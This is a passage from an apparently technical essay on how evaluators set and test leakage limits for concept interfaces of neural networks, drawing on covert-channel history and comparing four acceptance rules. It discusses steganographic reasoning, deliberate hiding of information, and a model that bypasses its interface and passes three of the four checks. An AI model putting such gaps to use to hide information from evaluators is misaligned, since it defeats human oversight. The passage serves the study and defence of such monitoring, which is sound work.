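A single leak also doesn't prove that an interface exceeds a nonzero leakage limit. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws this distinction for prompts. A breach is a prompt that leaks under at least one outcome of the system's random choices, while a certificate states that no permitted prompt leaks with a probability above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a prompt that leaks once in a million attempts is a breach but doesn't contradict the certificate. A single breach is therefore reason to reject the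 interface if the designer promised zero leakage, but not necessarily if the designer promised a bounded risk.

### Limits on covert channels

Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. A covert channel lets a program pass information in violation of a system's security policy. For example, many operating systems once numbered new processes in order. A program with access to secrets could start a process to send a 1, or not start one to send a 0. A second program could then read the bit by starting two processes of its own and checking whether their numbers were consecutive. Such a channel could typically carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random nearly closed it.

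The US Department of Defense (1985) gave numerical guidance in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*:

- More than 100 bits per second is high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most applications.
- Where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

The department accepted slow channels because many were built deep into system designs, and removing them could be expensive or slow the systems down for legitimate users.

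In 1993, the National Computer Security Center acknowledged in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It argued that the right limits depend on what the system protects.

One system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take over three minutes to leak one image, and in an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection. The center considered the threat negligible, partly because administrators would probably notice someone using the channel for that long, and thought a limit of 10,000 bits per second or more could be acceptable.

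The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes and is exposed for most of the time it is in use. The center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak. The limits for the two systems differ by a factor of five million. The center concluded that the officials who approve a system for a particular use should set the limits, since the system's designers can't know the threat in advance.

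Even a correct rate can mislead when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick, its second in 2 more, its third in 4 more, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The channel's capacity is the limit of the rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) as n grows, which is zero, yet it sends 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

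Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the fidelity with which it arrives. For instance, a designer might accept a 10-bit message leaking in a week but not in a second. They left the values to be set for each system and suggested tightening them for more sensitive information.

### What carries over to a trained network

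The numerical limits don't carry over to interfaces. A model that reads 1,000 X-rays a day and leaks a full bit in each one leaks about 0.012 bits per second. That is well below even the level at which the 1985 guidance recommended recording, although each bit could be the whole diagnosis, as in the running example. A rate per second made sense for programs that could transmit continuously, but it is more natural to measure an interface's leakage per decision.

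The small message criterion applies well to interfaces, because many of the harmful messages they can leak are very short. In the running example, the message is one bit long, leaks in a single case and is always correct. A designer can list such messages, including the label, a protected attribute and a patient's identity, and decide how reliably and in how many cases each is allowed to leak.

Small leaks can add up, so the number of cases matters. If each X-ray from a hospital leaks 0.01 bits about which hospital it came from, 1,000 of them can reveal up to 10 bits, enough to identify one hospital among 1,000. A head that handles each image separately can't combine these leaks, but someone with the stored readings can, and so can a system that keeps notes from one task to the next.

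Covert-channel analysis assumes that the sender is a program written to exploit the channel as efficiently as possible, so maximum capacity is a sensible measure. That assumption is harder to apply to a trained network, because usually nobody designs how it encodes information, and it may use only a tiny part of the capacity. The assumption becomes appropriate again if an attacker might have tampered with the training, or if a model might hide information deliberately.

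Security engineers also had advantages that an evaluator of a neural network lacks. They could search the source code for shared resources, identify each channel and sometimes close it without affecting legitimate communication. In a soft interface, the same number carries both the concept and the leak. An evaluator can easily log that number, but a value of 0.8 doesn't show whether it reflects uncertainty about a bone spur or encodes other information.

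### Four rules for accepting an interface

These ideas suggest four possible rules, which differ in what they assume.

| Rule | Main assumption | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a model known not to leak | The comparison model really has zero leakage, and the test is sensitive | Leaks smaller than the noise between runs |
| Upper confidence limit below a harm-based bound | The classifiers can read any leak that matters | Codes the classifiers can't read; rare, costly signals |
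| Capacity too small for the dangerous message | The list of dangerous messages is complete | Short messages; messages spread over many cases |
| No measurable reliance | The tests cover the ways people will use the model | Information that this head ignores but another reader could use |

**Comparison with a known-zero model** is the easiest rule to apply, and the least demanding when the evidence is poor. Parisini and colleagues use hard, independently trained models as a reference with no leakage. Suppose an evaluator trains five models of each kind, and CTL varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference in average CTL must then reach about 0.03 to be significant. For 200 equally common bird species, this is about 0.22 bits per concept, so a model could leak that much on average and still have a good chance of passing. Training fewer models would make passing easier.

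The evaluator can avoid rewarding weak tests by setting a margin first and accepting the model only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. But choosing the margin requires a judgment about harm, so this is a version of the harm-based rule. Artificial labels provide a safer reference for zero leakage than hard models do. I would use either reference only to check the measuring method, not to approve a model.

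The main advantage of a harm-based bound is that it makes the evaluator state what is at stake. However, the confidence limit covers only sampling error, and the impossibility results discussed earlier imply that an evaluator has no general way to show that no reader could extract more from a soft interface. The evaluator should therefore specify which readers the claim covers, for instance "no network of this size gains more than one point". The bound also conflicts with the case for benign leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency condition requires a model to leak nearly everything that its concepts lack.

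**A capacity limit** needs no test data and no assumption about readers. Eight hard concepts carry at most 8 bits per case, so a single case can't convey a 30-bit number that identifies one person in a billion. Four cases from the same person can carry 32 bits, which is enough if the encoder can recognise the person and split the number across the cases. A capacity limit can't rule out one-bit messages, because any interface that can report a single concept can also send one bit. It is most useful for small, hard interfaces that must not reveal identities, passwords or other long secrets.

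A reliance test comes closest to showing whether the displayed concepts determine the decision. If resampling leaves the output unchanged in all of 3,000 random swaps, the true rate of changes is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence about ordinary decisions, but the test could easily miss a signal sent once in 10,000 cases.

If the test uses corrections instead, passing means even less, because an evaluator can try only a few of the possible combinations. Twenty concepts allow about a million sets of corrections, and Verghese and colleagues point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts and that users can't be expected to verify them all. An evaluator can concentrate on the small sets that users are likely to choose, but only if someone has observed what users do.

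A model that bypasses its interface, like the energy-based one in *Measuring What Matters*, could pass three of the four rules. Its readings could satisfy a comparison or a harm-based bound, and swapping them wouldn't change its output. Only the capacity rule detects the bypass, because it counts everything the head receives. An evaluator using any other rule should first swap readings between cases with different concepts and check that the output changes.

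There are fewer ways to set a limit for written reasoning, because its capacity is so large and it has no true concept values to compare with. A harm-based limit can still apply to the steganographic gap or to a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing, because both are already measured in percentage points. Small limits again require many test problems. Comparing two models that are each about 80% accurate with a margin of one point takes about 12,000 problems, eight times as many as Anthropic used.

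For a medical model with a short list of concepts, I would combine a hard interface with a limit on misread cases, and add a reliance test if the head receives anything else. This gives up some accuracy, but the evidence is practical to gather and doesn't depend on guessing which decoder could find a leak. A soft interface may be worth using for its extra accuracy where mistakes do little harm or people check the answers by other means.

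### After retraining or a shift in inputs

A test result applies to one set of trained weights and one population of inputs. Retraining can produce a different code in the readings even if the data and design stay the same. If ten retrained models all pass, up to 26% of future ones could still fail, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 5% takes 59 passes in a row. Testing each new model before use usually takes less work.

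Replacing only the head doesn't change the information in the readings, but it can completely change which of that information the head relies on. Earlier estimates of leakage from the same readings therefore still apply, but earlier reliance tests do not.

Choosing between models can also bias a leakage test. If a designer trains 20 models with the same true leakage and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 1.9 standard errors too low on average. The designer should test the chosen model again on new data.

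A shift in inputs can increase leakage even if the model stays the same. If the mark that appeared in one image in 10,000 appears in one in ten at a new hospital, leakage about it rises from 0.0015 to 0.47 bits per case. Some guarantees still hold in weaker form if the shift is limited. If a leak changes the output in 0.1% of test cases, and no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common, it will change the output in at most 1% of the new cases. This bound doesn't apply to kinds of input that were absent from the test.

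A certificate for every permitted input is much stronger here than a test average. As *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* explains, a limit that holds for every prompt also holds for any selection of prompts, but observations on a selection can't establish the limit for the rest. Capacity limits have the same advantage. Eight hard concepts carry at most 8 bits at any hospital and after any retraining, as long as the software still passes on nothing else.
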